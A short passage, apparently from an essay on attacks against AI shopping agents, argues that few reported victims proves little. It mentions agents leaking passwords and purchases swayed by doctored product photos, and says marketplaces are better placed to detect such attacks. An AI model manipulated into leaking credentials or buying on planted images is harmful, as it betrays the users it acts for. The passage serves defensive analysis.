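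A lack of reported victims would be weak evidence that nobody is using these attacks, because some victims would not notice them. A user whose agent leaks a password may eventually see an unfamiliar login, but a purchase swayed by a doctored photo looks like any other. Marketplaces can detect this more easily than users, because they hold the original image files and can see which listings agents choose unusually often.
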